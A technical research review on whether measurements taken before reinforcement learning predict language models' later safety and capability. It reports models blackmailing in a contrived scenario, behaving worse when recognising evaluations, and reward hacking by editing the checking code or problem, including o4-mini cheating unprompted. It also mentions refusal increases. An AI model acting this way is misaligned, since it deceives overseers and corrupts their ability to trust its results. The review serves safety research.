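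Totals can also stay similar because changes cancel out. RL on coding tasks might raise the rate of cheating by five points while RL on safety prompts lowers it by five. A developer who copied only the coding part would then get a very different model. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety RL may achieve little, and that the alignment dilemmas may not measure the properties that RL affects.

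The 50,000 user prompts offer the best chance of catching rare problems, but the team thinks many of the flagged responses are false positives. Suppose RL triples a behaviour from 0.1% to 0.3% of responses, and the grading model catches every case but also flags 1% of harmless responses. The measured rates would be about 1.1% before RL and 1.3% after, which would look similar on a bar chart.

The result for evaluation awareness has a counterexample in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which describes a model that mentioned being in an alignment test more often as capabilities-focused RL went on. Such a change could raise or lower other scores. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it took the test to be about strategic ability.

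### The same pretrained Gemini with other responses

The post's title credits SFT, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and a reader asked how much each contributes. The Google DeepMind team's next post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, partly answers this question. It examines three traits of SFT-only Gemini: negative emotion, blackmail in a contrived scenario, and confusion about dates. To measure date confusion, the team asked the model to summarise documents dated 2026.

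The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only the source of the responses. The model showed both blackmail and date confusion when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they came from Olmo's own data. Runs with responses from GLM and Kimi models confirmed that the source mattered. Because every run started from the same base model, any base-model metric would have given them all the same score and missed the difference in blackmail, which appeared without any RL.

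Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team changed the prompts, regardless of which model had written the responses. After training on the same data, Olmo's base model also showed less negative emotion than Gemini's, so in this case a difference between the two pretrained models did last through SFT.

Role-play prompts made up roughly 5–10% of the SFT data, and Gemini's responses to them were enough to produce blackmail. When Google DeepMind replaced those responses with Olmo's, the blackmail went away. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the model learned the same tendency from milder examples in the rest of the data.

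In later work, Google DeepMind used midtraining documents and example conversations to give Gemini 3 Flash positive traits, which carried over to tests quite unlike the training data. The team reports no RL after this training, so the traits would reach a finished product only if RL preserved them, as it seems to have preserved the properties in the first comparison.

### Helpfulness training after safety training

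Plaut (2026) tested more directly whether safety training persists, by training models first for safety and then for helpfulness, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 agentic tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to handle dangerously. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without giving the amount, and an unsafe agent guesses. Grading models score safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

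Plaut used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their developers had already safety-trained them, yet one grader scored their safety at only 1.39 to 1.74. The models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Chat-style safety training had apparently not carried over to agentic tasks, so Plaut had to make the models safe before testing whether their safety would last.

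Both rounds of training used DPO. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts at the tasks from 27 models and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points, using safety scores in the first round and helpfulness scores in the second. Half the tasks were used for training and the other half for testing, with three different splits. One grading model supplied the training scores and another judged the result, so that a model could not succeed just by learning one grader's quirks.

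The measure of persistence compares three versions of each model, trained on safety only (S), on helpfulness only (H), and on safety and then helpfulness (S,H):

persistence = [safety(S,H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)].

With invented scores of 2.80 for S, 1.30 for H and 2.56 for S,H, persistence is (2.56 − 1.30)/(2.80 − 1.30), or 84%. The actual average was also 84% at both penalty strengths Plaut tried (β = 0.05 and 0.1). Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. A value above 100% means helpfulness training slightly improved safety, probably by chance.

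The order of training mattered a lot. When Plaut trained for helpfulness first and safety second, only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained at β = 0.05 and 4% at β = 0.1, and neither average is clearly different from zero. So training does not persist just because it came first. Plaut has also not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

This is weaker evidence about RL than about DPO, because the models did not train on their own outputs and so could not discover an unsafe shortcut that raised their helpfulness score. An online RL run would give them thousands of chances to do so.

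### One starting model, two RL outcomes

RL can also change safety scores substantially, including for the better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran RL twice from the same OpenAI model with equal compute. One run used a standard RL mixture. In the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with synthetic but realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered fifteen traits across twelve domains, including law, health and engineering.

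The model trained with the trait data scored better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not used in training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking and harmful requests, much the same topics as the Gemini tests.

In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model still cheated less than the model from the standard run on coding tasks that had no honest solution, scoring 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, against 0.136.

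Both recipes started from the same model, so no measurement of that model could have distinguished their outcomes. A metric that correctly predicted 0.136 for the standard recipe would have been 26 points too low for the recipe with health conversations. The experiment did not test whether a metric that misses the absolute score could still rank several base models under either recipe.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model with trait data refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. It also refused more often in everyday chat (2.7% versus 1.5%). But the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations built from real usage data. The published error bars cover variation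 between samples but not between training runs.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to test how well their alignment held up. On general alignment questions, the model trained with trait data scored 0.07 lower afterwards, while a model from before RL scored 0.46 lower. The researchers did not test the standard RL model this way, so heavy RL of any kind, rather than the trait data, might explain the smaller drop. If so, RL could preserve behaviour a model already has as well as overwrite it.

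### Whether the reward touches the behaviour

In OpenAI's most informative control, the model was trained on the same trait conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly over the standard run on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model trained with trait rewards improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore came mainly from the trait rewards rather than the conversations.

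This fits the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, which leaves the odds of a behaviour unchanged when it earns no extra reward. The formula may also explain why Gemini's scores could stay the same. If Google's RL tasks had graders that were hard to cheat, and its other rewards rarely depended on how the model handled a dilemma, RL probably had little effect on those behaviours. Google has not published enough about its rewards to confirm this.

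In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in political and moral opinions. They trained Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used 550 questions to track how often the models' responses on topics such as immigration were supportive, opposed or neutral. SFT on real chatbot conversations raised one model's share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training.

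Preference training after supervised fine-tuning usually changed the model's opinions less than the fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues tried DPO, a related method called SimPO, and PPO, an RL algorithm. They attribute the small effect to the preference data, because the chosen and rejected responses mostly expressed the same values. When they built pairs with different values, preference training could reshape the model's opinions. Even with the ordinary data, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

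The same explanation fits only half of Plaut's results. In the training data, safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), so choosing attempts for one score barely selected for or against the other. Safety persisted when the more helpful attempts were chosen, as the explanation predicts, but helpfulness collapsed when the safer attempts were chosen. Across the trained models, gains in one score went with losses in the other (R² = 0.77). The models may have learned safety mainly by stopping to ask, which reduces helpfulness, even though the data also contained attempts that were both safe and helpful. To predict such a side effect, a developer would need to know which version of a behaviour the model will learn, as well as what the reward favours.

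Two behaviours that earn the same reward can also change in frequency during reinforcement learning. In Geodesic's toy model, the one that starts out more common gains on the other, because the model samples it more often and so training reinforces it more. Suppose a model fails 80% of the time, and its successes split 60–40 between a careless and a careful way of working. When failures have fallen to 5%, the split is about 81–19. A second model that starts at 40–60 ends at 19–81. A metric measured before reinforcement learning would rank these two models correctly but get both rates badly wrong. The toy model leaves out the KL penalty, which would pull the split back towards its starting value.

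Safety scores do not move together much, so a developer has to consider the reward separately for each behaviour. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between alignment evaluations. If a model's refusal score stays the same after RL, that is therefore weak evidence that its reward hacking score will too.

### Where the safety data comes in

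The amount of safety data at each stage also affects how much RL can change. If SFT contains many examples of safe behaviour, most of the improvement over the base model happens before RL begins. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. They gave the models harmful requests from two benchmarks and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the final answers gave real help.

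| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruction version after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruction version after DPO and RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning version after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning version after DPO and RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement, as in Gemini. The instruction version also stayed safer than the reasoning version on both benchmarks from SFT to the end of training, but its unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled after SFT. RL may not have caused that increase, because DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and the RL that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench.

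The Olmo developers also released models that went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT and its safety examples. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench varied far more:

| RL training applied to the base model | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 10.3% |
| Mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

All five runs started from a base model with an unsafe rate of 39.0%. Because the runs differed in both their prompts and their rewards, Latif and colleagues do not attribute the spread in final unsafe rates to any single cause. But supervised fine-tuning had brought the two main versions within about six points of each other, and without it the final rates were 45 points apart.

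OpenAI's midtraining experiment fell between these cases because it had an SFT stage but no safety data in that stage. In the trait experiment, the safety data was in the RL stage, and 5% of the mixture was enough to move most of the scores. A developer relying on a measurement taken after SFT should therefore check what the planned RL run adds, even if it is a small share of the data. A developer relying on a base-model measurement should check the SFT data too, because the choice of SFT responses alone determined whether Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed anyone.

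## Mathematics models whose fine-tuning scores mislead about reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured the gap between SFT scores and RL results most thoroughly in mathematics, where the scores measure ability rather than safety. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on worked solutions and then with RLVR, using more than a million GPU hours. They tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks and averaged each model's accuracy over 64 attempts per question.

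In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variance in accuracy after RL (a correlation of about 0.66). The SFT score therefore helped predict RL results, but the model with the best SFT score was usually not the best after RL.

### Better SFT scores, worse final models

Repeating the same SFT examples kept raising the SFT score even after the model had begun to overfit. Eight passes over the data gave a higher SFT score than two, but a visibly worse model after RL. Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5% lower on one benchmark after SFT than models trained on repeated ones, but about 6% higher after RL. Some repetition did help, since with the same amount of SFT, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

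A model fine-tuned on the shortest worked solutions raised its score faster than one fine-tuned on randomly chosen solutions, because the shortest solutions resemble what the model already writes and it learns them quickly. But it then gained much less from RL and finished with a lower score than the other model.

Qwen3-4B showed the widest gap. It was the only one of the three main models that started as a base model, since the Llama and Mistral versions had already been instruction-trained. SFT raised Qwen's score substantially, but adding more SFT examples did not change the result after RL, and repeating examples made it worse. In one comparison of datasets, only those that included the longest solutions improved the final model.

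### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements a developer could take after SFT to predict the result of RL. One was the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which measures how badly the model predicts worked solutions it did not train on. With repeated passes over the data, this loss eventually rose while the benchmark score was still improving. The models whose loss had risen gained less from RL.

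The other predictor is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a researcher samples n responses and c of them are correct, the unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Kang and colleagues used k = 64, estimated from 256 responses per problem.

An invented example shows why this suits RL. One model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while a second model solves each problem 10% of the time. The first has the better pass@1 (50% against 10%), but the second has the better pass@64 (99.9% against 50%). In RL with 16 responses per problem, the first model's responses to a problem either all pass or all fail, so it receives no training signal. The second model has an 82% chance of at least one success on each problem, and RL can make those successes more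 common.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a similar dependence in small models trained on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models had mastered every skill but did not improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of SFT on complete solutions was enough to make RL work.

The table shows how well each measurement predicted accuracy after RL. Each cell gives Spearman's rank correlation, followed by R², the share of variance that a fitted line explained in models left out of the fit.

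| Models compared | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset, different SFT settings | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| Mistral, same dataset, different SFT settings | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Llama, different datasets, same SFT settings | 0.69 / 0.58 | Not applicable | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Mistral, different datasets, same SFT settings | 0.70 / 0.73 | Not applicable | 0.98 / 0.98 |

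The largest gain in R² was 0.50, for held-out loss on Mistral, and the largest gain in rank correlation was 0.28, for pass@64. Held-out loss cannot be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because it also reflects how closely each dataset resembles the held-out examples.

These gains were measured under narrow conditions. Each row covers 10 to 17 models, all built from the same starting model and trained with the same RL recipe, which had no KL penalty. Kang and colleagues left out the Qwen models because those models' results after RL were so close together. The predictors therefore have no reported scores for the model on which SFT accuracy failed most clearly.

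The R² values also depend on already having some RL results. Kang and colleagues first fitted a line to a few models that had been through RL, then used it to predict the accuracy of the rest. When they fitted the line to three Llama models trained on different datasets, pass@64 explained 89% of the variance in the other 14 models' accuracy, compared with 40% for pass@1. But they ran RL at least four times for each model, for up to five days a run, so the three models alone took at least 12 runs.

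### Checkpoints that pass@k cannot tell apart

Pass@k before RL shows whether a model can find a solution, but not whether it will keep finding solutions during RL. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen programming model with between 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT over the same 5,000 problems, then applied identical RL to each. More SFT raised pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered the best pass@10 reached during RL from 80.6% to 48.1%. Pass@64 before RL stayed between 89.7% and 93.2%, so it did not predict this drop.

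The gap was much smaller in a final evaluation with more samples, where the least and most heavily fine-tuned models had a pass@10 of 59.7% and 55.3%, respectively. By then, all five versions had a lower pass@10 than before RL.

Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a loss of variety. The recipe sampled eight responses to each problem, and when a model succeeds only 8.3% of the time, half of these groups contain only failures. The most heavily fine-tuned model's success rate fell to 2% during RL, at which point about 85% of the groups contained only failures and so gave no training signal. Adding a KL penalty did not help. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better warning sign. Its rank correlation with the result of RL was 0.69.

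In the same experiment on a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, RL preserved the ranking of the four versions. Their pass@1 before RL was 35% to 41%, far above the level at which the signal disappears. After RL, their pass@10 was between 84.1% and 88.4%. The same RL recipe, applied after the same kind of SFT, largely reversed the ranking in another model family.

Logic puzzles are another exception. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of weighting the tokens in SFT examples. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method with the best SFT score produced the worst model after RL. The methods' ranking by pass@k at large k did not always match their ranking after RL either. The researchers think this happens because SFT examples follow paths the model would rarely take on its own.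 When they gave less weight to tokens that led into such paths, accuracy after RL rose from 13.1% to 38.3%.

RL can also remove most of the differences that SFT created. In *PRIOR* (2026), which studies models that use tools to examine images, three models scored 59%, 47% and 43% after SFT, but 68%, 68% and 66% after RL. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and after RL (−0.06 to 0.00). SFT on eight examples with the right format but corrupted reasoning still raised final accuracy from 35% to 69%, presumably because it taught the model to present its answers in a usable form.

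### RL settles on one format from pretraining

A separate line of research examines which of a base model's habits RL strengthens. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical documents and up to three sets of solved problems, each with its own recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written in two different styles of code, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL directly to the base models, rewarding only correct answers to school-level word problems, and tracked which format the models used.

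RL moved each model towards a single format, usually within one pass over the training questions. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but after RL it wrote mainly in the TinyGSM style. An optimal policy under a very small KL penalty would have kept correct answers in both formats.

The starting shares of the two formats did not determine which one dominated after RL. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new base model used the formats in similar proportions to the old one, but RL shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style instead, even though its TinyGSM-style solutions were more accurate at the start. It also finished less accurate than the first model. In most of their other experiments, the format that was most accurate before RL became dominant.

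The format a model settled on during RL also depended on its size. A small model settled on TinyGSM code, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture moved to ordinary language. Before RL, ordinary language was the larger model's least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM code. A developer who ran RL on the small model first would have predicted the wrong format for the large one.

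The researchers also tried a method closer to SFT, which samples 64 solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original base model on them. This caused only a mild shift towards one format, so it would have given little warning that one format would dominate under RL. They suspect that restarting from the base model in each round limited the change. Raising the KL coefficient in RL from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language solutions, with similar final accuracy. It also kept pass@64 stable, whereas the weaker penalty let it fall slightly.

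That fall in pass@64 may depend on whether SFT comes before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 on school word problems but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of RL's effect comes from the reward at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, with five different rewards:

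| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before RL | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

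Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency, acquired before RL, to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 96%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

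Another model, a version of OLMo 2 that had been through SFT, was less accurate when it used code. It used code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without. Making models begin their answers with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered a Llama model's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Measuring how often a model uses code would therefore not predict whether using more code helps it.

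At the KL-penalised optimum, random rewards would change nothing, because no response earns more than another on average. The researchers attribute the change to clipping, a safeguard in the RL algorithm that stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it is 20% above its previous value. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but one with a probability of 85% never can, because its limit would be 102%. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does often. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve performance, though some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied a model's output is.

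Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning that the model had seen benchmark questions during pretraining, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that RL switches the model to recalling memorised answers. Results from Shao and colleagues are compatible with this. On a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

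The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several RL papers, including this one, for understating what models could do before training. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the paper's own team found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4% without any training. The apparent failure to predict RL results may therefore be partly due to poor measurement of the model before training. Base-model safety scores have the same weakness because they also depend on the wording of the prompt.

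### From ability to safety

Pass@k helps predict RL results in mathematics because it counts correct answers, which RL rewards. More successes before RL give training more correct answers to reinforce, and RL makes them more frequent. For a harmful behaviour, the same measurement shows whether RL is likely to encounter it, but not whether RL will then make it more or less common.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of responses, so it has a 47% chance of misbehaving at least once in 64 attempts. At the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.2, the 1% rate rises to 60% if the grader gives misbehaviour 1 point more than the alternatives, but falls to 0.007% if it gives 1 point less. Anyone using a safety metric built on pass@k would therefore also need to know how the grader scores misbehaviour.

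One possible metric is the share of responses passing the grader that are harmful. Suppose two models each exploit a flaw in the tests in 0.1% of responses, but one solves the tasks honestly 20% of the time and the other only 2%. Each has about a 6% chance of cheating at least once in 64 attempts, yet cheating makes up 0.5% of the first model's passing responses and 4.8% of the second's. If RL removed the failures without changing the mix of passing responses, the second model would cheat almost ten times as often as the first. None of these studies tested such a metric, and Zhao and colleagues' results show that RL may change the mix.

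Pass@k also needs tasks that a model cannot solve by guessing. Qu warns that many attempts can produce accidental successes when there are few possible answers. This rules out pass@k for a safety questionnaire with two options. A model that picks the misaligned option 5% of the time has a 96% chance of picking it at least once in 64 attempts, so nearly every model would look equally bad.

A safety team also needs to predict a different outcome than Kang and colleagues did. They reported the best result from several RL runs and checkpoints, which makes sense for a developer who will keep only the most accurate model. But the most accurate checkpoint may not be the safest, and a safety team needs to know how the released model will behave.

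The formats in *Echo Chamber* and the code in *Spurious Rewards* resemble many safety properties more closely than accuracy does, because the reward did not directly depend on either. Similarly, a grader that checks only the final answer does not directly reward a habit such as admitting uncertainty. Two base models that admit uncertainty equally often could therefore differ widely after RL, as did the two models with similar shares of each code format.

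Accuracy is the better comparison when a harmful behaviour itself earns the reward, as in reward hacking. In such cases, the number of successful hacks a model produces before RL should help predict what training will reinforce, if researchers count them on tasks where the model can fool the grader.

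## Reward hacking that grows from rare to dominant in coding runs

Researchers have tested how well a model's hacking rate before RL predicts its later hacking. They used small coding environments, where a program can distinguish real solutions from ones that only pass the tests.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an RL environment from an arithmetic game. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once. It also receives the code that will check its answer, which it can edit. RL trains on a proxy reward, which is 1 if the check passes, even if the model has edited it. The researchers separately compute a true reward, which is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A response counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. The model can do this by changing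 either the check or the problem.

### A few cheating examples in the SFT data

Without any extra SFT, only two of eight instruction-trained models learned to hack during RL. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on a stronger model's solutions, a common way to prepare them for RL. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were cheats. Without being asked to, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer.

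After SFT, the models still hacked close to 0% of the time, but their rates diverged during RL. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. Hacking rates measured after SFT therefore didn't show which of these models would hack after RL.

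The smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, so a developer who had tried this data on Qwen3-4B would have badly underestimated the risk for the larger Qwen3 model. Size may not explain the difference, because the researchers trained all the weights of the smaller models but only a small set of added weights in the larger ones.

Removing the few cheats from the data before SFT kept hacking near zero when Qwen2.5-7B went through the same RL, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. With the cheats left in the data, cutting the reward for detected hacks from 1 to 0.75 or less brought hacking below 20%.

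To isolate the effect of the proportion of cheats, Khalifa and colleagues built SFT sets of 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The table shows roughly where each model's hacking rate levelled off during RL.

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

All three models began hacking later when cheats made up 5% of the SFT examples than when they made up a larger share. For Llama, the share affected only how quickly hacking increased, while for the two Qwen models it also affected the final hacking rate. The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after SFT on nearly 200 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after SFT on 100 cheats among 2,000. The larger set also contained far more honest solutions,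 which may have made the model more likely to solve tasks honestly at the start of RL.

Qwen2.5-3B may show the same effect. It was one of two models that learned to hack without SFT, and its final hacking rate of about 60% was higher than after SFT with any of the three shares of cheats. Without SFT, it always cheated by changing the problem, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always changed the check. A metric that measures only one kind of cheating before RL could miss the kind that RL makes common.

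In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit, tested them on 13 others, and found another difference between model families. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. Smaller Qwen3 models had also been very slow to learn to hack in the group's RL runs, and EleutherAI suspects the two results are connected. But Qwen3-8B was among the models that hacked most in Countdown-Code, so a family that hacks little in one environment may hack more in another.

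### A higher starting rate and a later onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tests most directly whether the starting rate is enough. It covers 325 RL runs under 33 settings, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The tasks were programming problems with one of two loopholes. In one environment, the model could supply its own weak tests, and in the other it could write code that fitted only the examples in the problem statement. A program labelled every response as correct, a hack or something else.

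If Hₜ is the share of rollouts at step t that are hacks, the onset is

t₅₀ = min {t : Hₜ ≥ 0.5},

the first step at which at least half of them are. For a run that never gets there, Deng and colleagues record its last step.

They found that a model with a higher hacking rate before RL could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. One reason is that the overall hacking rate doesn't measure how often the model solves the same problems honestly. Suppose one of 16 responses to a problem passes by hacking and the other 15 fail. After the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, the hack has a weight of about 3.9. If eight of the other responses pass honestly, the hack's weight is only 0.9, and the eight honest solutions have a combined weight of 7.1. The hacking rate is one in 16 in both groups, but in the second RL mostly reinforces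 honest work.

The rate also doesn't show which hacks will spread. In the environment with visible examples, most early responses that passed only those examples were ordinary wrong programs. Code that stored the expected answers was much rarer, but it eventually dominated training, perhaps because it worked on more of the problems.

Even with the same starting model, the onset depended on the training setup. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 could make it earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come last, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. At less than half the default learning rate, no run seems to have reached onset.

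Chance also made a large difference. The researchers ran each of eight recipes ten times with different random seeds and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The median onset of hacking differed between the two groups by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that put the most hackable problems last. A single pilot run of the planned recipe, even at full size, is therefore weak evidence about when hacking will take over.

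### How SimHack simulates a run

SimHack is a simulator that forecasts the onset of reward hacking without running the planned training recipe. For each training prompt, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response. It does not model the language model's weights.

The researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the model many times on each prompt before RL. The simulator stores them as two logarithms,

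z(correct) = ln [p(correct)/p(other)] and z(hack) = ln [p(hack)/p(other)],

and represents all the effects of RL as an offset Δ added to each. Both offsets start at zero.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 20% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and fails 79% of the time. If training adds 1 to the log-probability of correct responses and 3 to that of hacks, then after renormalizing, the model is correct 35% of the time and hacks 13% of the time. If the amount added for hacks then rises to 5, hacking reaches 53% and correct responses fall to 19%, even though the amount added for correct responses is still 1.

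At each simulated step, the recipe determines which prompts come next. For each of these, the simulator draws as many random outcomes as the recipe has rollouts, using the current probabilities. It scores each outcome against the average for its prompt, as the real algorithm does. It then calculates an update for every prompt, including those outside the batch:

g = A × Δ + b.

The multiplicative term, A × Δ, strengthens or weakens changes training has already made. The additive term, b, can start a change where there was none, so a successful hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on another. Both A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. The simulator averages g over recent steps, scales it by the learning rate and adds it to Δ.

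Deng and colleagues fit the rules that produce A and b to step-by-step records of a few real runs, choosing the values that make the recorded behaviour most likely. They then simulate the planned recipe 100 times. Simulated outcomes are random, so the runs differ and give a range of onset times. The simulator still uses the starting rate, but separately for each prompt and in combination with the recipe.

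### Forecasts compared with real runs

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe. They then forecast the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. For comparison, they made a forecast from five real runs of each target recipe and checked both forecasts against the recipe's other five runs.

| Forecast based on | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
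|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 24% | 0.67 |
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |

A simulation can forecast better than real runs of the same recipe because it averages over 100 trajectories, so its forecast contains much less random variation. The median of five real runs is noisy, and the runs used to check it add their own noise to the comparison.

The recipe with the low learning rate makes both methods look slightly more accurate on average. Both have an error of exactly zero for it, probably because every run, real or simulated, was recorded as ending without an onset. Across the other seven recipes, the average error is about 13% for the simulator and 27% for the real runs.

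A cautious developer would care more about the runs that reach onset early than about the median. Deng and colleagues also forecast the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, using a score that penalises late warnings four times as heavily as early ones. On this forecast, the simulator was barely better than five real runs, with a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%, and it was worse on three of the eight recipes.

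The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. Running each of the eight recipes five times on the larger model would take almost 2,000 GPU hours. But the 133 hours exclude sampling the larger model before RL. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about 20 times as many as an average run of that model generates at the default settings. Sampling alone takes less compute than training, and the same samples can be reused for every recipe that starts from that model.

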